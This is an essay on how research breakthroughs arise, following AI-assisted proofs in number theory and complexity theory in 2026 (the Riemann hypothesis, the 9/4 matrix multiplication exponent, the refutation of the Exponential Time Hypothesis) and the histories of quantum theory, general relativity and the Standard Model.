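Understanding of the proof is much further behind. The outline Alpöge published with the code made no sense to experts, one of whom told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has used AI models to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright. On 25 November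 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. This version is far easier to study, though code of that length can still be very hard to follow. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

A readable account could also be wrong even if the code is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the written proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but anyone who now writes one will face it.

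For some purposes a field needs only to know that a statement is true. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out, and the condition now holds. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a test for primes that relied on the generalized hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, if the hypothesis holds, the test exposes any non-prime *n* with some trial number below 2(ln *n*)². For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 trials. This guarantee is now a theorem, and nobody has to understand the 17 million lines to use it. (Since 2002 there has been another fast test that never needed the hypothesis.)

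Researchers usually need to know why a statement is true before they can build on it. The theorem covers zeta and Dirichlet *L*-functions, but many other functions have a Riemann hypothesis of their own. Anyone who wants to extend the proof to them has to know which steps depend on special features of the first two families. Stepanov's theorem for curves, for example, was already known, but his method of proving it gave Alpöge a model for a much harder problem.

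AI may weaken this argument, because a model could extend a proof that no person understands. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. But even in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a person seems to have chosen the direction based on their understanding of an older method, although Claude did most of the technical work.

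Mathematicians have also begun using AI to understand the new proofs. A month before Alpöge's announcement, Tao invited people in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) to explore the arguments against Siegel zeros through the tenth discriminant problem, a related question about number systems that mathematicians settled in the 1960s. Since participants already knew the answer, the exercise could teach them only how the new arguments work.

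## Algorithms and hardness in theoretical computer science

Progress in theoretical computer science can be measured more directly than progress on the Riemann hypothesis, where neither measure tracked what mathematicians wanted to know. The goal is often a number, namely the rate at which the best possible algorithm's running time grows with the size of the input. Each proof that a faster algorithm exists lowers the best known rate, so decades of work on a problem can be plotted as a single curve.

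### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices uses *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the product, or *n*³ in total. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest exponent of *n* that algorithms can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the product has *n*² entries to write down.

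In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that ω is less than 3. Two 2 × 2 matrices normally take eight multiplications. If the first has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the top right entry of the product is af + bh. Strassen computed it as

a(f − h) + (a + b)h

This also has two multiplications, but each product is used in another entry too, and with sharing of this kind Strassen needed only seven products for all four entries. The entries can themselves be matrices, so he could repeat the method on smaller and smaller blocks. Each doubling of the size then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, and the exponent falls to log₂ 7, or about 2.807. For matrices of size 1,024, which takes ten doublings, the number of multiplications drops from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

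*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the main records since then. The last row below adds a result that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, the date of Zadeh's paper.

| Year | Record set by | Upper bound on ω | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 0.193 (from 3) |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 0.011 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 0.016 |
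| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1982 | Romani | 2.517 | 0.005 |
| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.4955 | 0.021 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.017 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 0.104 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 | 0.0018 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | 0.0008 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.372864 | 0.00004 |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.372860 | 0.000004 |
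| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 0.0010 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | 0.0003 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 0.0002 |
| 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.371159 | 0.00002 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 0.121 |

Between 1969 and 1990 the bound fell by 0.43. It then stayed unchanged for twenty years. The records from 2010 up to Zadeh's together lowered it by 0.0043, a hundredth of the 1969–1990 drop. OpenAI's result then lowered it by another 0.12 in a single step.

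In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4, so we can now calculate how much of the distance from 3 to 9/4 each record covered. Schönhage's record covered 34%, Strassen's first record 26%, OpenAI's 16% and the 1990 record 14%. Progress was very uneven, with these four of the eighteen records accounting for 90% of it. Nobody could have calculated these shares before ω was known. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, and in 1990 they would have estimated that the field had covered 62% of the distance, when it had covered 83%.

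The long stall came from the limits of one approach. Most records after 1986 used Strassen's laser method, in which researchers take an identity that computes several small products together, combine many copies of it, and extract as many separate matrix products as they can. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported, slightly prematurely, that the method had reached its limit with that year's record. Researchers later found combinations that the earlier analysis had discarded, but by October 2026, Zadeh was adjusting 212,820 numbers by computer to lower the bound by about 0.00002.

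OpenAI's 13-page proof instead started from identities for multiplying polynomials and combined them with a theory Strassen had published in the 1980s (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*). *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of new techniques in OpenAI's October release, traces the proof's main separation step to a Fourier-transform technique by Cohn and Umans, Strassen's work on approximating one computation by another, and a counting method from information theory. The new part was an inequality for blocks of a computation that share a factor. None of the three earlier ingredients came from the refinements that produced the records of 2010 to 2026, so funding for better records in those years mostly did not support the work that led to the solution.

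The original proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not give one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon supplied an explicit algorithm, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that no combination of the original proof's ingredients could achieve an exponent below 9/4. This barrier applied only to that method, and another long stall could have followed, but on 24 November OpenAI proved that ω equals 9/4, so no method can do better.

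Until then, the best lower bounds on the number of multiplications were only constant multiples of *n*², such as 2.5*n*². Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the new argument. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the compression would make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had doubted that ω was 2, but the existence of a proof surprised him more than the value. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

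The curve flattened near 2.37 because researchers had exhausted a method, and it will stay at 2.25 because nothing better exists. A planner looking only at the records could not have told the two kinds of plateau apart.

### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each involving at most three true-or-false variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. With *n* variables, exhaustive search tries up to 2ⁿ combinations. Better algorithms replace the 2 with a smaller base, and the savings are large even for 100 variables:

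| Selected records | Base | Approximate steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2 | 10³⁰ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618 | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Schöning, 1999 | 1.334 | 3 × 10¹² |
| Hertli, 2011 | 1.307 | 4 × 10¹¹ |

Timon Hertli set his record by proving that an algorithm from 1998 was faster than anyone had shown. By 2019, other researchers had lowered the base of the exponential running time by less than a further 0.0001.

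In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit on how far the base of the exponential running time for 3-SAT could fall. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis says that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If it is true, the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1. The slowing decline in the best known base seemed to fit this prediction.

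OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch, OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps for some constant *C*. The exponent per variable shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the algorithm eventually beats any fixed base above 1. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

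Simpler proofs followed within days, including one by Shiva Kintali. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) lists several ingredients that Kintali's proof combines. Sparsification splits a formula with many conditions into a manageable number of formulas with few conditions. Another step limits how often each variable occurs. Interpolation uses values at easier points to recover a value that is hard to compute directly.

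*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes the recursion that produces the gain. The algorithm treats the problem as a network whose connections carry bits, and it counts all the solutions instead of looking for one. Each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes it can handle and lowers the exponent per bit by a constant factor. Small savings compound, as they do in Strassen's nested blocks. The levels accumulate more slowly here, though, because Strassen gained one each time the matrix doubled in size. Starting from two nodes, five levels reach about four billion. If each level lowered the exponent by a factor of √2, the total reduction would be a factor of about √log *n*, the main term in the published bound.

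The smaller gains in the table contributed little to this. Those algorithms search by branching or random choices, and none works by counting. Research on why 3-SAT seemed hard contributed more. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, also developed sparsification with Francis Zane, and the refutation relied partly on that tool. Anthropic's 92 references also cover networks of this kind, counting problems and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. In one of those references, from 2024, Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski proved that a conjecture related to fast matrix multiplication and a conjecture about exponential running times can't both be true. In hindsight, their result was a warning that algebraic methods might overturn beliefs about hardness.

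A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page refutation, which they called elementary and self-contained (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). They used ChatGPT extensively but said the main ideas were their own. If an elementary argument of that length is enough, researchers probably didn't lack the tools to refute the hypothesis during the 27 years it stood. Most experts believed it, and many worked on deriving consequences from it.

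The algorithm has no practical use. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that no algorithm of this type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

The damage to theory was large because researchers had used the hypothesis to prove hundreds of other problems hard. Those proofs now rest on a false assumption, although many of their conclusions may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) identifies a partial replacement in a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new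 algorithm is far too slow to refute this hypothesis, and most of the old arguments still work under it in a weaker form.

### Small gains that overturned two hypotheses

Three weeks earlier, two other standard assumptions had been disproved. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and a clever method solves it in about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists had believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

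*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent in the running time for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. It simplifies and strengthens a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm would be 1.7% faster than a quadratic one on a list of a billion numbers, and twice as fast only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶.

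The result was a breakthrough for what it showed about hardness. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch counts around 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM and a similar number equivalent to all-pairs shortest paths. If one problem in a group has an algorithm with a lower exponent, they all do. The result also refuted several related hypotheses.

Gasarch's post reproduces notes he wrote two years earlier on why people believed these problems were hard. The reason he gave for P ≠ NP was structural, since a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in a huge class. For 3SUM, he had only his own opinion and the fact that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm. Those failures turned out to be poor evidence, perhaps because few attempts had used the right tools.

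Most of those tools were more than forty years old. The proof concerns multiplying a matrix with *N* rows and *D* columns by one with *D* rows and *N* columns. The product has *N*² entries, but the algorithm needs only about *N*²/√*D* of them. Calculating those one at a time takes *N*²√*D* steps, and writing down the whole product takes *N*². The new algorithm takes *N*²/*D*^0.063. It is a modified version of Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm, which was based on an identity by Schönhage, and it carries out only the operations that the wanted entries require. Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into this task.

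Vassilevska Williams had nearly found the proof herself. She had believed for years that some of the related conjectures were false, and she and her student Shyan Akmal had tried the same approach on other identities and recorded the attempts in notes from 2023. After seeing the proof, she gave those notes and Coppersmith's paper to two commercial Claude models. Both refuted the related conjectures in under half an hour, and a second prompt led them to an algorithm from which the rest follows by known results. Without the notes, each model failed three times. The experiment slightly favored the models, since she already knew which old paper to attach. The episode still fits the model of separate prerequisites very well, because nobody tried the last combination for three years.

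### P versus NP and its barriers

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not settle whether P equals NP. A 3-SAT algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of *n* would prove that they are equal, but the new algorithm is far slower. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote that if OpenAI's October release held up, it contained more progress in the field than the previous three decades combined, but that none of it brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

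The problem has no numerical record of progress. Some of the best-known results about it are barrier results, which prove that whole families of methods cannot solve it.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the relativization barrier in 1975. They imagined giving every computer the same oracle, a black box that answers questions of some fixed type in one step. P equals NP with a powerful enough oracle, but the two differ with an oracle that hides a string, because a lucky guess can be confirmed at once while a systematic search takes exponentially long. Most proofs at the time that compared kinds of computation would have worked unchanged with any oracle. Such a proof would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it can't settle whether P equals NP.

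Researchers then turned to circuits, networks of simple logic gates. If some NP problem needs circuits whose size grows faster than any power of the input length *n*, then P and NP differ. To prove that a problem needs such large circuits, researchers look for a property that the problem has and that no function with small circuits has. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich pointed out that existing proofs used properties that a fair share of all functions have and that are easy to check from a function's full table of values. They called such proofs natural. A natural proof gives an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random ones, but modern cryptography depends on functions with small circuits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If that cryptography is secure, natural proofs can't separate P from NP.

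Around 1990, researchers got past the first barrier with arithmetization. They turned logical formulas into polynomials, which they could evaluate at numbers other than 0 and 1, and used this to prove theorems that fail for some oracles. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that arithmetization was not enough to settle P versus NP either, a limit known as the algebrization barrier. They gave computers access to a polynomial version of the oracle as well as the oracle itself. Proofs by arithmetization remain valid under this change, but the answer to P versus NP still depends on the oracle.

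If progress means solving problems, a barrier result isn't progress, but it adds a good deal of understanding. Together, the three barriers show that a proof must use features of real computation that oracles and their polynomial versions hide, and that any property it relies on must be rare or hard to check. They also keep people from spending years on methods that can't work, which is one reason to consider pursuing similar results in alignment theory. They don't show much about how close a proof is, because each rules out one known family of methods and nobody knows how many families there are.

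### Jumps made from known parts

In 2010 Ryan Williams proved a circuit lower bound that gets around all three barriers. It concerns ACC circuits, which have a fixed number of layers and may use gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by some fixed number. Nobody had been able to show that these weak circuits fail even on NEXP, the enormous class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Williams argued by contradiction:

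1. Suppose small ACC circuits could solve every problem in NEXP.
2. By a theorem of Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson from 2002, every solvable instance would then have a solution that a small circuit can describe, even if the solution is exponentially long.
3. A computer could guess that circuit and check it with an algorithm that tests ACC circuits slightly faster than exhaustive search.
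4. It would then solve the hardest of these problems faster than a theorem from the 1970s allows.

The algorithm in the third step relied on a method from around 1990 for rewriting ACC circuits in a simpler form. Williams's main contribution was to connect a slightly better algorithm to a proof of hardness. As with 3SUM, a speed-up too small to matter in practice had large consequences for theory.

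Williams's 2025 result followed the same pattern. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that any calculation of *t* steps, on a standard model of a computer, needs only about *t*/log *t* units of memory. That bound stood for fifty years, until Williams reduced it to about √(*t* log *t*). Ignoring constant factors, this lowered the bound for a calculation of a trillion steps from 25 billion units to about 6 million.

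Williams divided the calculation into blocks of *b* steps, so that each block's result depends on those of a few earlier blocks. This turns the whole calculation into a tree about *t*/*b* levels deep. James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a way to evaluate such trees with very little memory, by reusing space that still holds other data and restoring the data afterwards. Their method needs about

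b + (t/b) × log b

units. Small blocks make the second term large and big blocks make the first term large. The best choice, *b* = √(*t* log *t*), gives Williams's bound. His proof was short because Cook and Mertz had already done much of the work, although they had been studying a different question. By October 2026, OpenAI's release included a simulation in about *t*^(2/5) for simpler machines with a single tape, which appears in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

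More lower bounds followed in November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes separate proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI, released on the same day, that VP and VNP differ. Researchers had treated this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The problem compares two formulas that add up the same products of entries in an *n* × *n* matrix. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign and is quick to compute. The permanent has no minus signs, and the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any power of *n*. The proven growth is only barely faster, though. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's bound overtakes *n*¹⁰ only when *n* reaches about 10⁴³⁴, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

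OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication turned out to contain another advance. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians noticed it after publication. To rule out faster multiplication, the model had shown that circuits for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. All earlier bounds of this kind for ordinary circuits had been proportional to the size of the input. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof and a new Lean proof that connects OpenAI's networks to ordinary circuits. The bound exceeds *n* only by a power of log *n*, whereas proving P ≠ NP by this route would require a bound that exceeds every power of *n*.

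## Physics, where new theories came quickly and then slowly

Between 1900 and the mid-1970s, physicists developed three basic theories: quantum mechanics, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics. No theory has replaced any of them since. Unlike mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, physicists can test ideas against measurements as well as by proof, so a shortage of data may explain part of the slowdown.

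### Quantum theory, 1900 to 1927

Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain how the light from a hot object is distributed over different wavelengths. In October 1900 Max Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements from Berlin. By December he had derived it by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the light and *h* is a tiny constant. Albert Einstein proposed in 1905 that light itself consists of such units. In 1913 Niels Bohr applied the idea to the hydrogen atom, assuming that its electron can occupy only certain orbits, numbered *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with energies of

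E = −13.6 / n² electronvolts

An electron that drops from the third orbit to the second loses 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or 1.9 electronvolts, which is the energy of hydrogen's red light. According to Physics World, Bohr had no theoretical justification for his assumption. Arnold Sommerfeld and others extended the model with mathematics that astronomers had developed for planets.

The extended model explained how an electric field splits hydrogen's spectral lines, but it failed for helium, the next simplest atom. *Coulomb oscillations as a remedy for the helium atom* (2007) lists attempts to model helium by Sommerfeld, Bohr, Kramers, Van Vleck and several others. In 1923 Max Born and Werner Heisenberg concluded that a consistent calculation "leads to wrong values for the energy terms", and this failure deepened the sense of crisis, according to *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (2025). Wolfgang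 Pauli showed that the theory even contradicted itself for hydrogen in crossed electric and magnetic fields, where an allowed orbit could turn into a forbidden one that ran into the nucleus. *Rise and fall of the old quantum theory* (2008) calls this the final straw.

In 1925 Heisenberg gave up orbits and worked only with quantities that experimenters could in principle observe, such as the frequencies of emitted light. Born recognised Heisenberg's tables of numbers as matrices, which mathematicians had studied since the 1850s. The result of multiplying matrices depends on their order, and for position *q* and momentum *p* the new theory required

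pq − qp = h / (2πi)

A few months later Erwin Schrödinger developed an equivalent theory based on waves. He drew on Louis de Broglie's recent proposal that particles have wavelengths and on William Rowan Hamilton's nineteenth-century analogy between optics and mechanics. Physicists could now calculate helium's lowest energy with an error of about 5% using the simplest method and less than 2% using a slightly better one. Heisenberg explained why helium has two separate sets of spectral lines, and in 1927 he added the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely position and momentum can both be defined.

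By 1924, physicists had produced a quarter of a century of models that contradicted one another and often the data. Yet much of that work contributed to quantum mechanics. Heisenberg's 1925 paper built on one he had written with Hans Kramers about how atoms scatter light. *Putting probabilities first* (2019) notes that Schrödinger's calculation for hydrogen in an electric field closely resembled the one in the old quantum theory. *Arches and Scaffolds*, a history of theory change in physics, compares such older theories to the scaffolding on which builders erect an arch. As the breakthrough view holds, results in the wrong terms did not add up to an answer by themselves, but they supplied correct formulas and showed exactly where the model of orbiting electrons failed.

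### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

Einstein's special relativity of 1905 does not allow any influence to travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun also moves 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers had known of this small discrepancy since 1859, and most of them looked for unseen matter near the Sun instead of a new theory of gravity.

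Einstein started from a principle he stated in 1907. People in free fall do not feel their own weight, so within a small enough region nobody can distinguish gravity from acceleration. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity must be a curvature of space and time, and he needed mathematics he did not know. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854 and which Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had made into a practical method of calculation by 1900. The equations Einstein was looking for had the form

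curvature = constant × density of energy and momentum

but there were several ways to define the left-hand side. In a notebook from the winter of 1912–13 he wrote down the correct equations for weak gravity. He then discarded them on physical grounds, as *The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts* describes, because he wrongly thought they conflicted with Newton's theory in the cases where that theory works. In 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, which held only in certain systems of coordinates.

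Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, estimated that such difficulties delayed the theory by about three years, although the 1913 version already contained nearly everything essential. Einstein returned to the discarded approach in November 1915 and had the final equations by the end of the month. Within days of returning to it, he had also derived the missing 43 arcseconds. He could work so quickly because he and his friend Michele Besso had already done the same calculation for the 1913 theory, which gave only 18. In 1919 British astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight and found roughly the 1.75 arcseconds Einstein had predicted, twice the Newtonian value.

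Very few people did this research, and they did it one step at a time. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) describes a small circle of helpers around him. A larger group might have caught the 1912 mistake sooner. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915 and was close to the same equations by November, but by then Einstein had done most of the physics.

### The Standard Model, 1954 to the mid-1970s

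The Standard Model describes all the known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Far more people helped develop it than general relativity, and several of its central ideas existed for years before anyone found the right use for them.

The main difficulty in the 1950s was the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. The existing theory worked as a first approximation, but refining the approximation gave infinite answers. Physicists had already removed infinities from the quantum theory of electromagnetism by renormalization, which absorbs them into a few measured quantities such as the electron's mass and charge. With the weak force, each further approximation produced new kinds of infinity, so no fixed number of measured quantities could absorb them all.

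Weinberg's *The Making of the Standard Model* describes three good ideas from this period that took a long time to mature. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills built a theory in which a symmetry determines the form of a force. Their theory required the particles that carry the force to have no mass, and physicists would already have noticed such particles. The second idea, from around 1960, was that the laws of physics can have a symmetry that empty space lacks. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and separately François Englert and Robert Brout, showed that combining the two ideas could give these particles mass. The third idea was that protons and neutrons consist of quarks.

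Sheldon Glashow proposed a model in 1961 that unified the weak force with electromagnetism, but he had to add the particles' masses without explaining their origin. In *The Standard Model of Particle Physics* (2014), the physicist Tom Kibble recalls that no one combined Glashow's model with the new source of mass until three years after 1964. Steven Weinberg spent part of that time applying the same mathematics to the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In 1967 he realised that it described the weak force and electromagnetism instead. Abdus Salam reached the same model independently.

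The model predicted the masses of two heavy particles, the W and the Z, in terms of a single unknown angle θ:

m(W) = 37.3 / sin θ        m(Z) = m(W) / cos θ

The masses are in GeV, a unit slightly larger than the mass of a proton. Experiments later showed that sin² θ is about 0.23, which gives predicted masses of 78 for the W and 89 for the Z. The measured values are 80.4 and 91.2, and higher-order corrections account for the difference. But physicists could calculate those corrections only if the theory was renormalizable. Weinberg and Salam both guessed that it was, but neither could prove it. Weinberg blamed his failure on his dislike of path integrals, a method that Richard Feynman had introduced in his 1942 thesis.

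In 1971 Gerard 't Hooft, a student of Martinus Veltman, used path integrals to complete the most important part of the proof, and others finished it the next year. Physicists had hardly cited Weinberg's 1967 paper until then. Weinberg recalls that there was then "a tremendous upsurge of interest", and theorists worked out what experimenters should look for.

The model predicted neutral currents, reactions in which a neutrino strikes a particle without either changing its electric charge. A team at the European laboratory CERN found them in 1973. Two experiments in 1976 seemed to contradict the model, and theorists proposed many ugly alternatives before a 1978 result from Stanford settled the question in the model's favor. Also in 1973, David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, showed that forces of the Yang–Mills type can become weaker at high energies. This explained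 why quarks inside a proton behave almost as if they were free, and gave physicists a theory of the strong force.

*Conference Summary and Outlook* (2018) traces the ingredients of the Standard Model back to 1927. The repeated independent discoveries fit the model of separate prerequisites well. Glashow, Weinberg, and Salam with John Ward all arrived at the same symmetry because, according to Weinberg, they had no other choice once they had decided which particles to include. But having all the parts available was not enough, since three years passed before anyone combined them into the 1967 model, and most theorists then ignored it for four more.

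### Whether foundational physics has stalled

In 2006 the physicist Lee Smolin, in *The Trouble with Physics*, and the mathematician Peter Woit, in *Not Even Wrong*, argued that fundamental theory had stopped making progress and that physicists had invested too heavily in string theory. String theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, and no experiment has yet confirmed it. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has extended the criticism to the whole field. In *The crisis in physics is not only about physics* (2019), she dates the last real progress to the mid-1970s and points out that physicists have known about problems such as dark matter and the missing quantum theory of gravity for more than 80 years.

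Hossenfelder blames the slowdown on theorists' methods. In *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics* (Nautilus), she counts tens of thousands of wrong predictions about what the Large Hadron Collider would find beyond the Standard Model. Many theorists had tried to make the existing theory prettier, but she doesn't think its lack of beauty is a real problem. She wants them to work on mathematically well-defined problems instead, and wants institutions to stop rewarding work for being popular with colleagues.

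Hossenfelder also estimates that 40 years of work starting a century ago corresponds to only about 14 months of work today, because the number of physicists grew about a hundredfold between 1900 and 2000. She says she doesn't mean the estimate seriously, and it assumes that an hour of work achieves as much now as it did then. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, progress depends on the proportional increase in total effort. At a steady rate of growth, 40 years multiplies the total by about six in either century, so physicists today should expect about as much progress as their predecessors made, rather than the 34 times as much that her estimate implies.

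The long gap is less surprising than it looks, even if breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate. Three theories in 75 years is one every 25 years, and at that rate the chance of none in the next 50 is e⁻², or about 14%. This figure is rough because measuring the rate over a field's most productive period overestimates the normal rate. Scientific American's *It's the End of Fundamental Physics... Again* makes a similar point, that long gaps between upheavals are common in the history of science.

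The more common reply is that experiments have been out of reach. Hanson, who studied physics before he became an economist, wrote in *Can Foundational Physics Be Saved?* that theory slowed mainly for lack of new data. Physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to become strong at around 10¹⁹ GeV, nearly 10¹⁵ times the roughly 14,000 GeV that the Large Hadron Collider has reached. Big Think adds that the success of existing theories is a bigger obstacle than groupthink, because a rival theory has to match everything they get right. Hossenfelder agrees that experiments have become much harder, but complains that theorists did not change their methods in response.

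Defenders of the field also argue that theory has advanced without new particles. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out that a black hole has an entropy proportional to its surface area. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa derived the same formula for certain idealised black holes by counting states in string theory. A year later Juan Maldacena proposed that a theory of gravity in one kind of curved space is equivalent to a theory without gravity on its boundary. If progress means understanding what existing theories imply, this was a productive period, though nobody has shown by experiment that these results describe the actual universe.

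Weinberg said he emphasised how slowly the ideas behind the Standard Model matured partly to encourage string theorists, but the comparison has become less encouraging with time. Yang and Mills's idea gained experimental support after 19 years, whereas string theory still has none 52 years after physicists first proposed it as a theory of gravity. The lack of new tested theories is real, but its cause is hard to establish because either poor methods or inaccessible experiments would produce it.

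### How far breakthroughs depend on data

If breakthroughs in physics simply followed new data, new theories should appear soon after the measurements they explain. Planck's formula did. For the others, the gap was often long:

| Theory | Problem it solved | Problem known since | Theory found | Early test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck's formula | Light from hot objects at long wavelengths | 1900 | 1900 | The same measurements |
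| General relativity | Mercury's orbit, and a conflict between two theories | 1859 and 1905 | 1915 | Bending of starlight, 1919 |
| Unified theory of the weak force and electromagnetism | Infinities in the older theory | 1950s | 1967 | Neutral currents, 1973 |

Weinberg (1998) wrote in The New York Review of Books that in the years before the Standard Model, particle physicists had more than enough data but lacked a convincing theory to explain them. Until 1957, mistaken experiments also gave physicists a false picture of the weak force, which discouraged them from applying Yang and Mills's idea to it. In 1998, physicists found evidence that neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model did not allow, and astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Neither surprise has yet led to a new fundamental theory.

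Researchers also need some theory to recognise what they have observed. In 1970 experimenters measured a ratio of reaction rates as 0.12 ± 0.06. Two years later Weinberg calculated that neutral currents should make it between 0.15 and 0.25. He later suspected that the experimenters had seen neutral currents, though they had reported their figure only as an upper limit. Kuhn thought that discovering a new thing takes both an observation and an understanding of what it is, and that either can come first. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, found that the Nobel-winning physics discoveries of the past 53 years agree with this account.

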